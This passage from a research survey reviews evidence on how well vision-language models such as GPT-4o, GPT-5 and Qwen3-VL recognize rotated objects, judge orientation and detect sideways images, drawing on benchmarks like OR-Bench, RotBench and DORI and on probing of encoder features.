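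The gains on unusual views are probably somewhat inflated, because the largest were on ImageNet-V+, which shows the same collection of 1,000 synthetic objects that MVCap draws on. OpenCLIP gained 17 to 22 points there, but an average of only 5 to 8 points on the other three tests. The largest MetaCLIP improved only on ImageNet-V and ImageNet-V+, and lost nearly 2 points on each of the other two tests, which other groups had built. A model with better pretraining therefore had much less to gain. MVCap renders objects only from the upper hemisphere, so it shows few of the undersides visible when objects are overturned.

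Ruan and colleagues used InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, to write the captions, but it called the same couch a couch from some sides and a bed from others. They had to put the correct category in each prompt to get consistent captions. The link between unusual views and the right word therefore came from existing category labels rather than from the captioner's own recognition of the objects.

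The researchers also replaced the CLIP encoder in the vision-language model LLaVA with the fine-tuned one. By the strictest measure, the share of the 13-billion-parameter version's captions for ImageNet-V+ that included the right category rose from 21.2% to 26.4%. On real photographs of objects in unusual poses, the score hardly changed, from 48.6% to 48.2%.

### Whether current models can name rotated objects

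No published study seems to have tested the newest multimodal models on naming objects in unusual poses. The best direct evidence comes from 2024 models, and the results depend heavily on how researchers choose the poses.

Models did much worse on images from AdvDreamer, also from 2024, than on Ollikka and colleagues' random rotations. To make the images, Ruan and colleagues cut an object out of a photograph, reconstructed it in 3D, searched for a position, size and rotation that made an image encoder fail, and blended the altered object back into the scene. GPT-4o's scores for describing these images and answering questions about them fell by almost 50%. The method favors natural-looking images, but it has to fill in sides of the object that the photograph doesn't show, so some failures may be due to distorted shapes. It also searches for worst cases, so the result doesn't indicate how often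 GPT-4o would fail on a randomly turned object.

The answer format matters about as much as the images. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave GPT-4o the same 625 ordinary ImageNet photographs with different sets of possible answers:

| Possible answers | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct name and three random ones | 99.6% |
| The correct name and three that a strong classifier often confuses with it | 90.7% |
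| All 1,000 ImageNet names | 74.7% |

Lucky guesses don't explain these differences. Correcting for a 25% chance of guessing right lowers the first score only to 99.5% and the second to 87.5%. A short list also leaves out most of the plausible wrong answers. Mistakes in ImageNet's labels caused some of the apparent errors. When the researchers corrected the labels, the model's accuracy with all 1,000 names rose to 81.3%.

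Letting a model answer in its own words doesn't have a consistent effect on accuracy either. On a larger set of photographs, Kisel and colleagues matched each free answer to the closest ImageNet name. GPT-4o was 5.5 points less accurate this way than when it chose from the full list of names, while Qwen3-VL, an open model, was 2 points more accurate.

Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on rotated objects when choosing between two names, so the score is weak evidence of how well it would name those objects unaided. Comparing its scores on upright and rotated objects in the same format is still fair.

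### Detecting a rotation without measuring it

*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51 tests of the kind clinicians and psychologists give to people. On average, the models slightly outperformed healthy adults at recognizing objects. They were far worse at simpler tasks, such as comparing the lengths or orientations of lines. On 16 to 18 tests, each model scored more than two standard deviations below the human average, which would count as a clinical impairment in a patient.

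*3DSRBench* (2024) found a similar split when the camera moved. It tested models on spatial relations, such as which of two objects is closer, in scenes rendered from common and uncommon viewpoints. GPT-4o's accuracy was 13.5% lower in relative terms at uncommon viewpoints than at common ones, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 32.2% lower, although Gemini 1.5 Pro had been much better than GPT-4o at naming rotated objects.

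The most detailed measurements of how well models judge rotation come from OR-Bench, a set of 2,109 questions that *Rotated, but How Far?* introduced in 2026. The questions use photographs of 73 products on a turntable, so they cover only rotation about the vertical axis. The twelve models tested included OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Question about two views of an object | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.4 | People |
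|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object rotated? | 87.8% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Is the rotation small, medium or large? (chance 33.3%) | 40.5% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Is it less than, equal to or more than 90 degrees? (chance 33.3%) | 37.9% | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| Which of nine angles is it? (chance 11.1%) | 21.7% | 34.6% | 56.5% |

People also found the exact angle difficult, but they usually chose a neighboring one, such as 45 degrees instead of 30. The models mostly gave standard angles. In three open models that the researchers examined closely, 92% to nearly 100% of answers to the last question were 0, 90 or 180 degrees, although all nine angles were possible. The models answered 90 degrees to most questions rather than rounding to the nearest standard angle, which would turn 150 into 180. The answer of 90 was right only 12.9% of the time, barely more often than chance. The pattern remained when the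 researchers removed the images, so it comes largely from the language model's existing bias toward certain angles.

DORI, the orientation test by Tasnim and colleagues, covers more situations, with 33,656 questions about 67 kinds of object. The 24 models tested did worst when they had to combine rotations about several axes or judge how objects were turned relative to one another. Every question offers "Cannot be determined" as an answer, because some objects, such as balls, have no front, and the front of others may be hidden.

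### Encoder or language model

In a vision-language model, a language model produces the answer from the image encoder's features. An object's orientation could be missing from those features, or the language model could fail to use it.

*Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* favors the second explanation, because linear formulas could accurately predict in-plane orientation from the encoders' features. But the researchers used only a few base pictures, rotated each in steps of 1 degree, and fitted separate formulas to each set of rotated pictures. A typical test image therefore differed by only a degree or two from a training image of the same picture. The accurate predictions show that the features change in an orderly way as a picture turns, but not that one formula could predict the orientation of any new object, which a language model would need.

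In a harder OR-Bench test, linear classifiers were trained on some objects and tested on others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifiers scored about 98 at detecting a rotation from the encoder's features, 28 to 30 at judging whether it was small, medium or large, and 15 to 20 at choosing the exact angle. The encoders therefore lose some of the information needed to determine the rotation, or at least make it hard to extract. This is consistent with the much better result for in-plane rotation, since rotation in depth reveals new surfaces and the classifiers had not been trained on the objects in this test.

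The language model also fails to use much of the coarse information it receives about rotation. Using the model's features from just before it answered, a linear classifier judged the size of the rotation 17 to 19 points better than the model did. For exact angles, the difference was no more than 1.4 points, so the features held little information that the model failed to use.

Based on this finding, the researchers developed RotationCue, which uses a small decoder to predict from the encoder's features whether the rotation is small, medium or large, and adds the prediction to the question as text. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average over all eight OR-Bench tasks from 46.8% to 58.0%, above GPT-5.4's 54.4%. Supplying the true size of the rotation instead of a prediction raised the average only to 65.3%, compared with 81.8% for people, so the model still had trouble drawing conclusions from accurate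 information about the rotation.

Part of the problem may be that training data rarely describe orientation. In *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 3D reconstruction software to label which way objects face, and turned the labels into more than 700,000 training examples. A vision-language model trained on these examples estimated orientation much better than earlier models. The researchers also had the model output plus and minus signs as separate symbols, because one wrong sign can reverse the direction an object is estimated to face.

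### Sideways pictures

In-plane rotation hides nothing, so recognizing that a photograph is sideways should be easier than judging a rotation in depth. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, showed models photographs in four orientations and asked how far each had been turned counterclockwise. The table gives the results for 50 photographs, without step-by-step reasoning in the prompt:

| Observer | Upright | 90° | Upside down | 270° |
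|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |

The human scores are slightly inflated because the researchers discarded any picture that at least two of their three evaluators got wrong. The models' main difficulty was telling 90-degree rotations from 270-degree ones. GPT-5's scores for the two add up to 100%, as they would if it always detected that a picture was sideways but guessed the direction. Fine-tuning an open model on 1,000 other photographs raised its accuracy on upside-down pictures to about 80%, but whenever its accuracy improved at 90 degrees it fell at 270, and vice versa.

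Niu and colleagues worked around this by using the models' skill with upright and upside-down pictures. They turned each picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked the model separately how far each copy was rotated, and subtracted the extra rotation from each answer. Two of the four copies are always upright or upside down, so the most common answer is usually right. GPT-4o's accuracy on pictures turned by 270 degrees rose from 21% to 86%. But the method requires four answers for each picture and only works if the possible angles are known in advance.

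Predicting the result of a rotation is harder still. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, showed nine open models short strings of characters and asked what they would read after a half turn, which changes 86 to 98, for example. Most of the models could read both the original and the turned string when shown them, usually with more than 90% accuracy, but the best one predicted the turned string only 6.1% of the time. They also did badly when they received the string as text, so the weakness isn't only visual. In another test, the models had to pick the correct rotated version of a picture whose meaning changes when it is turned upside down. They chose from four candidates, and their accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

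### What reasoning adds

People recognize rotated objects better when they have more time, so models that reason before answering might also do better. So far, the results for orientation are inconsistent.

Asking models to reason step by step hardly helped on OR-Bench. The average score rose from 46.8% to 47.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 42.3% to 43.1% for an earlier Qwen model, but fell from 43.0% to 39.7% for InternVL3.5-8B. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the scores to between 44.4% and 52.3%, still below RotationCue's.

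In RotBench, reasoning often shifted errors from one direction of rotation to the other. With reasoning, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 63% to 88% at 90 degrees but fell from 19% to 3% at 270. Adding three further rotated copies of the picture, with instructions for using them, improved the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, in both directions, from 50% to 71% at 90 degrees and from 40% to 74% at 270.

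The largest improvements came on a much simpler task. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, used the eye-test chart on which the letter E points left, right, up or down. They compared the fast and thinking modes of four consumer chatbots:

| Chatbot | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% |
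| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% |

The averages don't show how much accuracy could depend on the direction of the E. In fast mode, Claude was right about every E on a chart where they all pointed down and wrong about every E on one where they all pointed up. Thinking raised its score on the upward chart to only 35.1%. Thinking may have helped much more elsewhere because a chatbot can work out an E's direction from a description in words, such as which side is open, whereas a rotation in depth is hard to describe this way. Wasif and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the companies' thinking modes may differ in more than the amount of reasoning.

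There is even less evidence on whether reasoning helps models name objects. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) found in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* that reasoning models such as o3 improved on geometric tasks like estimating depth and the direction of surfaces. But o4-mini, another reasoning model, named only 55.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 77.2% for GPT-4o. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two models differ in other ways and o4-mini did better when given fewer pictures at once. Nobody seems to have compared the same model with and without reasoning on naming rotated objects, which would be the closest counterpart to giving people more time.
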